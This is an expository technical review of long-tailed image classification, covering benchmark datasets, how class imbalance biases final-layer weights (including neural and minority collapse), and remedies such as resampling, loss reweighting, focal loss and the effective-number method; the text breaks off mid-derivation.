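# Long-tailed classes and within-class variation in deep image classification

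## Long-tailed image data and how classifiers are tested on it

Long-tailed image classification is the task of training a program to sort images into classes when a few classes supply most of the example images and most classes supply very few. The name comes from the curve formed by plotting the number of images in each class, from largest to smallest, which falls steeply and then runs on in a long, low tail. Collections of wildlife photographs follow this pattern because some species are more abundant and easier to photograph than others, as Song and Belongie (2018) pointed out in *Introducing the iNaturalist 2018 Challenge*. Collections of images of factory defects and rare diseases follow it too.

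A head class has many training images, and a tail class has few. Deep networks tend to recognise head classes well and tail classes badly. A similar imbalance occurs within a class, where some appearances are common and others rare.

### How an image classifier is built

A deep image classifier has two parts. The first and much larger part is a stack of layers that turns an image $x$ into a vector of numbers, the features $\Phi(x)$. The second part is the last layer, the final classifier. It holds one weight vector $w_y$ and one bias $b_y$ for each class $y$, and it scores the features against them:

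$$z_y = w_y^\top \Phi(x) + b_y$$

The score $z_y$ is the logit of class $y$. The softmax function turns the logits of all $C$ classes into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_y = \frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp(z_j)}$$

The program predicts the class with the highest probability. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The usual measure of how wrong a prediction is in training is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. In the example, the loss is about 0.41 if the first class is correct and about 2.41 if the third is. Ordinary training adjusts both parts of the network together, in many small steps, to lower the average loss over all training images.

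That average is where class size comes in. Let class $y$ have $n_y$ of the $N$ training images, let $\pi_y = n_y/N$ be its share (its label prior), and let $L_y$ be the mean loss on its images. Then

$$L_{\text{train}} = \sum_{y} \pi_y L_y, \qquad L_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{y} L_y$$

Training lowers the quantity on the left, but a user who cares about every class equally wants the one on the right lowered. If one class has 1,280 images and another has 5, the same reduction in a class's mean loss lowers the training average 256 times as much when it comes from the larger class. *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (De Alvis and Seneviratne, 2024) reports that large classes dominate the net gradient (the combined direction of each adjustment), so their error drops quickly in the early steps while the error on small classes rises. The network then improves on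 the small classes only slowly.

### What counts as a long tail

The standard measure of unevenness is the imbalance factor, which is the number of images in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2019) reports a factor of only 1.78 for the full ImageNet training set, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The wildlife dataset iNaturalist 2018 has a factor of 500.

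The imbalance factor depends only on the largest and smallest classes, so it doesn't show how class sizes vary between them. *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (2019) compared two patterns on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, both with a factor of 100. In the first, class sizes decayed exponentially. In the second, called step imbalance, half the classes kept all their images and the other half kept one in a hundred. Ordinary training gave an error of 29.6% on the exponential version and 36.7% on the step version, although the step version has about twice as many training images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the two patterns gave almost the same error.

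Many authors use "imbalanced" and "long-tailed" interchangeably. In *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning*, Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues (2024) reserve "long-tailed" for data in which tail classes greatly outnumber head classes, class size falls quickly and then flattens, and the tail classes together hold a substantial amount of data. They define the term by these properties rather than by a single statistical distribution. When they fitted a generalised Pareto curve (a family of power laws) to iNaturalist 2018, it did not match every part of the data. Under their definition, a ten-class dataset is called long-tailed mostly by convention.

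### Scarcity, imbalance and within-class variation

Three difficulties usually arrive together in long-tailed data, and papers often blame one for the effects of another.

A class is scarce when it has few images, regardless of how many the other classes have. In a dataset with five images of every class, the classes are balanced but all scarce. Researchers study scarcity in a separate field, few-shot learning, where they typically train a model on a balanced set of classes with many images each and then test it on new classes with 1 to 20 images each. Imbalance means that class sizes differ. A dataset with 100,000 images of one class and 1,000 of another has an imbalance factor of 100, even though neither class is scarce.

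In the long-tailed versions of CIFAR, the same imbalance factor can leave very different numbers of images in the smallest class. At a factor of 100, the smallest class has 50 images in CIFAR-10-LT and 5 in CIFAR-100-LT. Cui and colleagues trained the same 32-layer network on both. Compared with training on the full, balanced data, the error at a factor of 100 rose from 6.6% to 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 29.1% to 61.7% on CIFAR-100. Neither rise is due to imbalance alone, because making the data long-tailed also removed more than three quarters of the 50,000 training images. Training on a balanced set of the reduced size would also have lowered accuracy somewhat, but the comparison doesn't include that control.

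Within-class variation is the range of appearances that one class covers. Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2017), in *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset*, note that animals of one species differ by sex and age and appear in different surroundings, whereas copies of a mass-produced object differ mainly in pose, lighting and colour. A class can therefore have many images and still lack variety. Cui and colleagues base their method on this idea, reasoning that the more images a class already has, the more likely the next one is to nearly duplicate an existing one.

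The number of training images alone does not predict accuracy well. On the 2017 edition of iNaturalist, Van Horn and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of training images but varied widely among classes of similar size. Reptile species averaged 122 training images each, and the best network identified 45.9% of their test images correctly. Fungus species averaged 48 training images each, and accuracy was 74.0%. These figures do not show how much of the gap comes from variation within each species and how much from species that look alike.

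Scarcity and narrow variation also tend to occur in the same classes. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, observe that the few images of a tail class often share a setting, such as speedboats on open sea, so a network can easily use the water as a cue for the class. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100 and another on its long-tailed version, then compared maps of the image regions behind each prediction. The maps agreed closely for head classes and much less for tail classes. The network trained on the full dataset had seen more tail images as well as more varied ones, so the difference could come from scarcity, narrow variation or both.

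### The standard benchmarks

Most experiments in the field use five datasets. Researchers made four of them by removing images from ordinary datasets so that class sizes became uneven, and the fifth is naturally uneven.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Largest and smallest class | Imbalance factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT (at factor 100) | 10 | about 12,400 | 5,000 and 50 | 100 |
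| CIFAR-100-LT (at factor 100) | 100 | about 10,900 | 500 and 5 | 100 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,846 | 1,280 and 5 | 256 |
| Places-LT | 365 | 62,500 | 4,980 and 5 | 996 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,513 | 1,000 and 2 | 500 |

**CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT.** The original CIFAR sets each have 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. Cui and colleagues number the classes from 0 and keep $n_i\mu^i$ of the $n_i$ training images in class $i$, with $\mu$ between 0 and 1. They leave the test images unchanged. The choice of $\mu$ sets the imbalance factor, and the original experiments used factors of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200. For CIFAR-100 at a factor of 100, $\mu$ is about 0.955, so each class is about 4.5% smaller than the one before. Training on such small images takes little compute, which makes these sets convenient for controlled comparisons.

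Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019) created **ImageNet-LT** in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* by sampling ImageNet so that class sizes follow a Pareto distribution, a power law, with exponent 6. A smaller exponent would give a longer tail. The sample keeps about one in eleven images. *To Balance or Not to Balance* (2019) reports 20,000 validation images and 50,000 test images. The validation set averages 20 images per class, four times as many as the smallest class has for training. Researchers who tune on it therefore use more labelled tail images than the training counts suggest.

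**Places-LT** is a version of Places-2, a collection of scene photographs, that the same team thinned in a similar way. Liu and colleagues give its size as 184,500 images, but *To Balance or Not to Balance* counts 62,500 for training, 7,300 for validation and 36,500 for testing, and later papers such as *Learning from Neighbors* (2024) also use 62,500. Experiments on Places-LT commonly start from a 152-layer network already trained on the full, balanced ImageNet, so scores on it are weak evidence of how well a method learns from long-tailed data alone.

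**iNaturalist 2018.** The imbalance in this dataset is natural, not created by removing images. The pictures come from iNaturalist, a website where naturalists post photographs and the community agrees on the species. The organisers of the 2017 edition required at least 20 observers per species and split each species' images by photographer, so that a network could not score well by recognising one person's camera or favourite location. The 2018 edition has more species and a longer tail. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 24,426 validation images, exactly three per species, and researchers usually report accuracy on these. With three images, the accuracy for a single species can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so only averages over many species are informative.

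### Balanced tests and reporting groups

A test set with the same class proportions as the training set would largely hide failure on rare classes. In CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, the three largest classes hold 79% of the training images. A classifier that recognised those three perfectly and got every image of the other seven wrong would score 79% on test data with the training proportions, but 30% on a test set with equally many images of each class.

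For this reason, the standard benchmarks use a balanced test set. ImageNet-LT, for instance, has 50 test images per class, according to *Long-Tailed Recognition by Mutual Information Maximization between Latent Features and Ground-Truth Labels* (2023). Overall accuracy on such a set equals balanced accuracy, the mean of the per-class accuracies.

Liu and colleagues also introduced the three groups that papers still use to break down their results. Many covers classes with more than 100 training images, Medium those with 20 to 100, and Few those with fewer than 20. Every class has the same number of test images, so the groups differ only in their training data. Because the boundaries are absolute counts, they reflect how few images a class has rather than how imbalanced the dataset is. For example, CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance factor of 100 has no Few classes.

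In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained ResNeXt-50, a widely used 50-layer network, on ImageNet-LT in the ordinary way, as a baseline for training the features and classifier separately. It scored 65.9% on Many classes, 37.5% on Medium and 7.7% on Few, or 44.4% overall. These scores imply that Few classes make up only about 14% of the total, so even on a balanced test set, a ten-point gain on them raises the overall score by less than 1.5 points. A reader has to look at the group scores to see how well a classifier handles rare classes.

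Baseline accuracy also depends heavily on the training recipe. Liu and colleagues reported 20.9% overall accuracy for ordinary training of a small 10-layer network on ImageNet-LT (40.9% on Many, 0.4% on Few). Kang and colleagues reported 34.8% for ordinary training of a network of the same design. This 14-point gap is as large as many published improvements, so comparisons are safest between methods that one team ran under the same conditions.

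Better training methods have since raised accuracy on both Many and Few classes. The review by Zhang and colleagues lists a 2022 method, SADE, at 66.5% on Many and 43.5% on Few classes of ImageNet-LT. In *VICAL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary training on CIFAR-100-LT with their own method, which combines several classifiers and trains them to give consistent predictions. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 73.6% on Many classes and from 6.3% to 33.9% on Few classes, which still leaves a gap of about 40 points. On iNaturalist 2018, their method scored 75.5% on Many, 78.1% on Medium and 77.3% on Few, so the group averages there show almost no remaining penalty for rarity.

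An average can still hide a class on which the classifier fails completely. If a classifier gets 90% on one class and 10% on another, the ordinary mean is 50%, but the harmonic mean, which is more sensitive to low values, is 18%. Some researchers therefore report the harmonic mean or the accuracy of the worst class. A method may also score higher just because it improves the network in general, and De Alvis and Seneviratne describe a measure called relative accuracy to address this. It is the score after long-tailed training divided by the best score that the same network reaches after balanced training, with or without the method. Across nine methods on ImageNet-LT, relative accuracy ranged from 71.9% to 92.6%.

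A balanced test set treats every class as equally important. Zhang and colleagues point out that the images a system meets in use may be long-tailed too, in which case equal weighting no longer matches the errors its users will see. The set-up also balances only class sizes. In Wan and colleagues' formal definition, training and test images of a given class come from the same distribution. An appearance that is rare among a class's training images is then equally rare among its test images, so a classifier can miss it without lowering its score much, unless the benchmark also balances attributes such as background.

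## How class frequency biases the final classifier

A network trained on long-tailed data tends to give head classes higher logits than a balanced test set warrants. This is partly because the optimal probabilities for the training data reflect the class frequencies. The rest of the bias comes from how training changes the lengths and directions of the final classifier's weight vectors.

### The label prior in the logits

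Consider all the training images that look like a given image $x$. Their average cross-entropy loss is lowest when each predicted probability $p_y$ equals the share of those images that belongs to class $y$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training would therefore lead to $P(y \mid x)$, the true probability of each class given the image, for the mix of classes in the training data. Bayes' rule splits the ratio of two such probabilities into two factors:

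$$\frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(b \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid a)}{P(x \mid b)} \times \frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}$$

The likelihood ratio $P(x \mid a)/P(x \mid b)$ compares how often an image like $x$ occurs within each class. It is the evidence in the image itself. The prior odds $\pi_a/\pi_b$ depend only on how many training images each class has. Under the softmax function, $p_a/p_b = \exp(z_a - z_b)$, so taking logarithms gives

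$$z_a - z_b = \log\frac{P(x \mid a)}{P(x \mid b)} + \log\frac{n_a}{n_b}$$

The largest class in ImageNet-LT has 1,280 images and the smallest has 5, so the prior odds are 256 to 1 in favour of the largest class. This raises its logit by $\log 256 \approx 5.5$ relative to that of the smallest class. The smallest class gets the higher logit only when the image evidence favours it by more than 256 to 1.

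On a balanced test set the prior odds are 1 to 1, so any evidence in favour of the rare class should be enough to choose it. Suppose there are only two classes, and an image is 100 times as likely to occur in the rare class as in the common one. The image then belongs to the rare class with probability 100/101, or 99%, but the classifier would estimate 100/356, or 28%, and predict the common class.

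The 28% figure would be correct if the test images had the same class proportions as the training images. The prior causes errors only because the test weights the classes differently, and one group of remedies subtracts the log prior from the logits.

The derivation applies to a classifier that has learned the true probabilities. An overparameterised network can instead assign a probability near 1 to the correct class of every training image, whatever the class sizes. Its predictions on new images then depend on the weight vectors that training produced.

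### Pulls and pushes on the weight vectors

For a training image with correct class $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weight vector of class $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial w_j} = \begin{cases} -(1-p_y)\,\Phi(x) & \text{if } j = y \\ p_j\,\Phi(x) & \text{if } j \neq y \end{cases}$$

For each image, gradient descent moves the weight vector of the correct class towards the image's features, in proportion to $1-p_y$, and moves the weight vector of every other class $j$ away from them, in proportion to $p_j$.

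Early in training on ImageNet-LT, the predicted probabilities of all 1,000 classes are near 0.001. Over one pass through the 115,846 images, the weight vector of the smallest class receives five pulls with a total strength of about 5, and 115,841 pushes with a total strength of about 116. For the largest class, the pulls add up to about 1,279 and the pushes to about 115. In a balanced dataset of the same size, both totals would be about 116 for every class.

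These totals ignore direction, and pushes in opposite directions would cancel. But in many networks the features come out of a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two feature vectors without negative entries are never more than 90 degrees apart, so the pushes tend to add up.

The pushes weaken as the predicted probability of the tail class falls. The loss gradient with respect to the bias $b_j$, averaged over the training set, is the mean predicted probability of class $j$ minus its label prior $\pi_j$. Without a penalty on the biases, training therefore converges only when the mean predicted probability of each class equals its label prior.

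Timing adds to the difference because networks learn from small batches of images. Head classes appear in almost every batch, while tail classes appear only occasionally (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*). With batches of 128, one pass over ImageNet-LT takes 906 steps, and a class with five images can pull on its weight vector in at most five of them.

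One visible symptom is the length, or norm, of the weight vectors. Kang and colleagues, among others, observed that it grows with class size. Apart from the bias, a logit is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them:

$$w_y^\top \Phi(x) = \lVert w_y \rVert \, \lVert \Phi(x) \rVert \cos\theta_y$$

Suppose the head and tail weight vectors are at right angles and have lengths 2 and 1. A unit-length feature vector between them, 60 degrees from the head vector and 30 degrees from the tail vector, scores $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ for the head class and 0.87 for the tail class. The classifier therefore predicts the head class, even though the feature vector is much closer in angle to the tail vector. For this reason, some methods rescale the norms of the weight vectors after training. Class frequency also affects the angles between weight vectors, which rescaling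 does not change.

### Neural collapse on balanced data

To work out what imbalance does to both lengths and angles, theorists start from a regularity in balanced data. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho trained networks on balanced datasets well past the point where they classified every training image correctly. They found the same pattern across datasets and network designs, and named it neural collapse:

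- The features of all training images of a class converge to one point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and are as far apart in angle as possible.
- Each weight vector points in the direction of its class mean.
- The classifier chooses the class whose mean lies nearest to the features.

The class means form a simplex equiangular tight frame. For $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is $-1/(C-1)$. Three means lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, four point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and ten are about 96 degrees apart. The arrangement needs at least $C-1$ feature dimensions. It is symmetric across classes, so it is a natural baseline for measuring the effect of class size.

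### The Layer-Peeled Model and Minority Collapse

A full network is too complicated for an exact analysis of its best solution. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, kept only the last layer. They replaced everything below it with free variables, one feature vector $h_{y,i}$ for image $i$ of class $y$. The model minimises the ordinary average loss,

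$$\min_{w,\,h}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y=1}^{C}\sum_{i=1}^{n_y} -\log\frac{\exp(w_y^\top h_{y,i})}{\sum_{j}\exp(w_j^\top h_{y,i})}$$

subject to limits on the average squared length of the weights and of the features:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{y}\lVert w_y\rVert^2 \le E_W, \qquad \frac{1}{C}\sum_{y}\frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{i}\lVert h_{y,i}\rVert^2 \le E_H$$

Treating the features as free assumes that a large enough network can produce almost any features it needs for its training images. The limits stand in for weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Without them, making the vectors longer could always reduce the loss further.

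For balanced classes, Fang and colleagues proved that every optimal solution of the model shows neural collapse. For imbalanced classes, they studied a simple case in which each majority class has $n_A$ images and each minority class has $n_B$, giving an imbalance factor of $R = n_A/n_B$. As $R$ rises, the angles between the minority weight vectors shrink, and above a finite threshold the minority classes all share a single weight vector. They called this Minority Collapse. They found the threshold by solving the model numerically, and proved the collapse only in the limit as $R$ goes to infinity.

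A network in this state gives all minority classes the same probability for every image. It may still separate them from the majority classes, but it can only guess among them. This failure adds little to the average loss. With seven classes of 5,000 images and three classes of 5, confusing the three small classes with one another adds a loss of $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ on each of 15 images, which is less than 0.0005 when averaged over all 35,015 images. The minority and majority classes share a limited total weight length, and most of the available reduction in loss comes from the majority classes.

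Fang and colleagues then looked for the effect in real networks by training VGG13, a 13-layer image network, on subsets of CIFAR-10 with seven majority classes of 5,000 images and three minority classes of varying size. The cosine between the minority weight vectors rose with $R$ and reached 1, and their model predicted the point where it reached 1 especially accurately. They showed the fit in a graph but did not state a numerical error. They also took the limits $E_W$ and $E_H$ from the trained networks, so the model did not predict the threshold from the data alone.

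The threshold for full collapse depends heavily on weight decay. In *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022), judging from its graphs, the threshold appears to be an imbalance factor of around 100 with a strong weight decay of 0.005, and above 1,000 with the more usual 0.0005. At the usual setting, full collapse there required more imbalance than ImageNet-LT has.

Another experiment by Fang and colleagues separates the effect of imbalance from that of scarcity. They gave each minority class 5 or 6 training images and each majority class either the same number or 1,000 times as many. Test accuracy on the minority classes was lower in the imbalanced version. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes, a ResNet-18 network trained with seven majority classes at the 1,000-fold ratio got only 5.5% of minority test images right, below the 10% expected from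 random guessing. It assigned many of the minority test images to majority classes.

### Lengths and angles below the collapse threshold

Thrampoulidis and colleagues solved a closely related model exactly. They considered training with a vanishingly small penalty on weights and features, where the solution maximises the margin, meaning the lead of the correct logit over the others. All features of a class still collapse to their mean, and every training image has the same margin, whatever the size of its class. However, the weight vectors no longer have equal lengths or equal angles between them, or line up exactly with the class means.

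For equal numbers of majority and minority classes, the squared ratio of weight lengths is

$$\frac{\lVert w_A\rVert^2}{\lVert w_B\rVert^2} = \frac{(1-2/C)\sqrt{R} + \sqrt{(R+1)/2}\,/\,C}{(1-2/C) + \sqrt{(R+1)/2}\,/\,C}$$

where $A$ stands for a majority class and $B$ for a minority class. Their formulas give the following values for five majority and five minority classes:

| Imbalance factor | Weight length, majority ÷ minority | Feature length, majority ÷ minority | Angle between majority weights | Angle between minority weights |
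|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 96° | 96° |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.59 | 98° | 88° |
| 100 | 2.4 | 0.34 | 99° | 70° |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.19 | 99° | 48° |

The angles between the majority-class weight vectors barely change, while those between the minority-class vectors shrink. On the training images, long features compensate for the short minority-class weight vectors and keep the margins equal.

In this model the minority vectors merge only as the imbalance factor goes to infinity. This is consistent with the results of Fang and colleagues, because their calculations all had finite limits on weights and features. Minority Collapse also rules out zero training error, because a network cannot correctly classify images from several classes that share a weight vector. Together, the two results show that a complete merger at finite imbalance requires regularisation, which is a penalty or limit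 on vector length.

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the exact threshold for cross-entropy loss with penalties of strength $\lambda_W$ on the weights and $\lambda_H$ on the features. The minority classes merge when

$$n_B \le N^2 \lambda_W \lambda_H$$

They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 subsets with explicit penalties of this kind, and the merger occurred where the formula predicted. In one setting with strong penalties, an imbalance factor of only 3 was enough to cause it, with 300 images in each of five majority classes and 100 in each of five minority classes. The theory was less accurate about complete collapse, in which all classes merge. With three majority and seven minority classes, it predicted this at $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H} = 0.0102$, but the network collapsed between 0.0086 and 0.0094.

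Hong and Ling also showed that the geometry depends on more than the imbalance factor. If all classes grow in proportion while the penalties weaken to match, the geometry moves back towards the balanced one, but the remaining difference shrinks only with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

Real features often come out of a ReLU and cannot be negative. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, added this restriction and obtained explicit formulas for any set of class sizes. Features again collapse to their class means $h_y$. The means are now at right angles to one another, with lengths that depend on class size, and each weight vector follows from them:

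$$w_y \propto C\sqrt{n_y}\,h_y - \sum_{m=1}^{C}\sqrt{n_m}\,h_m$$

This is a modified form of the alignment in neural collapse, with each class mean scaled by the square root of its class size. A larger class never has a shorter weight vector than a smaller one, and the weight vectors of majority classes lie further apart than those of minority classes. Feature length does not necessarily fall as class size rises. Margins on training images also differ between classes. For the penalties in one of the CIFAR-10 experiments, the formula gives a margin of 5.7 for classes of 1,000 images and 6.5 for classes of 5,000.

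Dang and colleagues' collapse threshold is $C/(C-1)$ times Hong and Ling's and applies to each class separately. It increases with the square of the total number of training images, $N^2$, so adding images to head classes can push a tail class below it. With $\lambda_W = 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda_H = 10^{-5}$, the values Dang and colleagues used on CIFAR-100, a dataset as large as ImageNet-LT would have a threshold of about 13 images per class. This is only an illustration, since ordinary training applies weight decay to all layers and doesn't explicitly penalize the features.

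In *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) extended these results to other losses and to empty classes, which have a weight vector but no training images. They proved that when all weight and feature vectors are fixed at length 1, minimising the plain mean of the class losses ($L_{\text{balanced}}$ in the notation above) restores the fully symmetric arrangement, however uneven the classes are. In the extreme case of imbalance, where some classes are empty, the weight vectors of those classes become identical to each other and perpendicular to all the others as the loss approaches its minimum.

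### From training images to test images

All these models treat features as free variables. A real network computes features from pixels, so it cannot place each training image wherever the loss would be lowest, and the same layers must also handle new images. The theorems describe the best possible solution, which training may approach slowly. Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG13 for 350 epochs (passes through the data), continuing long after training error had reached zero. The weights and features came closer to the predicted geometry than to the balanced one, but convergence slowed as imbalance grew, and the features matched the prediction less closely than the weights did.

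The same experiments show that the geometry does little to determine test accuracy. At an imbalance factor of 100, with 50 images in each of five minority classes, ResNet-18 had a minority test error of 98.1% on CIFAR-10, 28.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 6.2% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The predicted lengths and angles are the same for all three datasets because they depend only on the number of classes and their relative sizes. The difference in error must come from how well the features of new images match those of the training images.

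Restoring the symmetric solution in theory does not guarantee better results either. Minimising the mean of the class losses means weighting each image by the inverse of its class size. Wang and colleagues tried these weights on CIFAR-100-LT with a 32-layer network. Accuracy rose from 45.5% to 47.7% at an imbalance factor of 50, but fell from 41.6% to 38.2% at 100 and from 36.8% to 25.3% at 200. It is unclear from these scores alone whether the network failed to reach the symmetric solution or reached it without classifying test images any better.

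Hwang, Hur and Kim (2026), in *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal*, argue that complete collapse is the wrong goal for tail classes. With free features, the best solution is the same whether a class has five images or five thousand, so it cannot reflect the greater uncertainty of estimates from few images. Their statistical model assumes that spreading out a class's features reduces the error that comes from having few examples, although it also brings the features closer to the decision boundary. Under this assumption, some spread gives a lower test error than none when a class has fewer than a certain number of images. They leave open a proof for trained networks.

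Their measurements show that tail features do not always spread more than head features on new images. After cross-entropy training, the test features of Few classes were 1.33 times as spread out as those of Many classes on CIFAR-100-LT, but only 1.01 times on iNaturalist 2018. The symmetric arrangement is impossible in their iNaturalist network because it has only 2,048 feature dimensions for 8,142 classes.

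## Resampling and reweighting the training data

In ordinary training, each class contributes to the average loss in proportion to its number of images. The oldest remedies for class imbalance change these proportions without adding new images. Resampling shows the network images of rare classes more often, and reweighting multiplies their loss by a larger number.

### The sampling rule

Most resampling schemes use one formula for the probability that the next training image comes from class $j$:

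$$p_j^{\text{sample}} = \frac{n_j^{\,q}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} n_i^{\,q}}$$

With $q=1$, every image is equally likely to be drawn, so classes appear in proportion to their size, as in ordinary training. Class-balanced sampling uses $q=0$, which selects each class with probability $1/C$ and then draws one of that class's images at random. Square-root sampling uses $q=1/2$ and reduces an imbalance factor of 100 to 10.

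The table shows the rule applied to CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, where the largest class has 500 images and the smallest has 5. A pass is about 10,850 draws, equal to the number of training images.

| $q$ | Images per batch of 128, largest class | Images per batch of 128, smallest class | Showings of each image per pass, largest class | Showings of each image per pass, smallest class |
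|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 3.3 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.22 | 22 |

The expected loss under this rule is $\sum_j p_j^{\text{sample}} L_j$. Class-balanced sampling therefore minimises $L_{\text{balanced}}$, the unweighted mean of the class losses. Progressively balanced sampling starts with the ordinary class proportions and shifts gradually to equal ones by the end of training.

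Two older methods change the dataset. Random oversampling copies images from the smaller classes until every class matches the largest in size, and random undersampling discards images from the larger classes until every class matches the smallest. On ImageNet-LT, full oversampling would produce 1.28 million images, 91% of them copies, and full undersampling would keep only 5,000 of the 115,846 originals. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) warns that copying can make a network overfit tail classes, fitting their training images closely but doing badly on new ones, and that discarding images can lower accuracy on head classes.

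### A systematic test in convolutional networks

Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017) compared these methods in *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, training 22,500 small networks on MNIST, 640 on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. Most of the training sets had step imbalance, with a varying number of minority classes. The imbalance factor went up to 5,000 on MNIST, 50 on CIFAR-10 and 100 on ImageNet.

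Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For each class, the AUC is the probability that a random image of that class gets a higher score for the class than a random image from the other classes. They averaged the AUC over all classes, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, oversampling was the best method in almost every setting and never did much worse than ordinary training. Undersampling often did worse than ordinary training, though it came close to oversampling when most classes were minority classes. On MNIST with an original imbalance factor of 1,000, partial oversampling always helped less than removing the imbalance completely. Imbalance also did more damage on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset. It took about 100 times as much imbalance on MNIST to cause a similar drop in AUC.

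The ImageNet results were different:

| Minority classes (of 1,000) | Imbalance factor | Ordinary training | Oversampling | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 99.41 | 99.35 | 96.85 |
| 800 | 50 | 96.31 | 95.06 | 94.98 |
| 900 | 100 (mean of three runs) | 90.42 | 88.31 | 85.39 |

Buda and colleagues advised caution about the lower scores for oversampling because repeated runs of undersampling had differed by more than 4 points. But the other two methods varied much less between runs. At a factor of 100, ordinary training varied by 0.7 points and oversampling by 0.2, so the 2.1-point gap between them is unlikely to be chance. The gap could still be due to the training settings, which came from work on the full ImageNet.

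AUC also does not measure one intended effect of resampling, the removal of a constant advantage for head classes, because multiplying all scores for one class by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Buda and colleagues found that dividing each predicted probability by the label prior raised accuracy and worked particularly well with oversampling.

*A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (Buda et al., 2018) concluded that oversampling does not cause overfitting in these networks. In its CIFAR-10 example, the gap between training and test accuracy did not grow during training. But each minority class had 100 images, far more than the smallest classes of the long-tailed benchmarks.

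### Weighting the loss by class size

Reweighting keeps the sampling unchanged and multiplies the loss on each image of class $y$ by a weight $c_y$. The average training loss becomes $\sum_y \pi_y c_y L_y$. Weights proportional to $n_y^{\,q-1}$ produce the same average loss as sampling with exponent $q$. Inverse-frequency weights, $c_y = N/(C n_y)$, correspond to class-balanced sampling, and on ImageNet-LT they range from 0.09 for the largest class to 23 for the smallest.

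Buda and colleagues considered resampling and reweighting equivalent and tested only resampling. Both methods give each class the same average contribution to training, but they spread it differently across steps. With inverse-frequency weights and batches of 128, a five-image class in ImageNet-LT contributes to at most five of the 906 steps in a pass, with each image weighted 23 times as heavily as usual. With class-balanced sampling, the class contributes to about 109 steps at normal weight.

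Statisticians call this technique importance weighting. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, explain that the full weights give an unbiased estimate of the loss on the target data but are numerically unstable in small samples. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias. A power of one half gives weights proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_y}$, the counterpart of square-root sampling.

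### Focal loss

Focal loss weights images by difficulty. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for programs that search an image for objects by checking around 100,000 candidate locations. Nearly all of these locations are empty background that the program classifies easily, but together their small losses can outweigh the losses on the few real objects. For an image with predicted probability $p_y$ for the correct class, focal loss is

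$$-(1-p_y)^\gamma \log p_y$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With $\gamma = 2$, the value that worked best for Lin and colleagues, it is 100 times smaller than cross-entropy when $p_y = 0.9$, but at most four times smaller when $p_y$ is 0.5 or less. They also multiplied the loss by a class weight, which improved accuracy slightly.

Without that class weight, focal loss does not depend on class size. Cui and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100-LT with three values of $\gamma$ and five imbalance factors, and it never changed the error by more than one percentage point. A likely reason is that a network can memorise the few images of a tail class. Once the network assigns high probabilities to their correct labels, focal loss reduces their weight, even if the network still misclassifies new images of that class.

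### The effective number of images

The class-balanced loss of Cui and colleagues accounts for near-duplicate images within a class. They model the possible images of a class as a space of volume $V$, in which each image covers a region of volume 1. To simplify the calculation, they assume that a new image falls either entirely inside the region already covered or entirely outside it.

Let $E_n$ be the expected volume that $n$ images cover. The $n$th image lands inside the covered region with probability $E_{n-1}/V$ and otherwise adds 1, so

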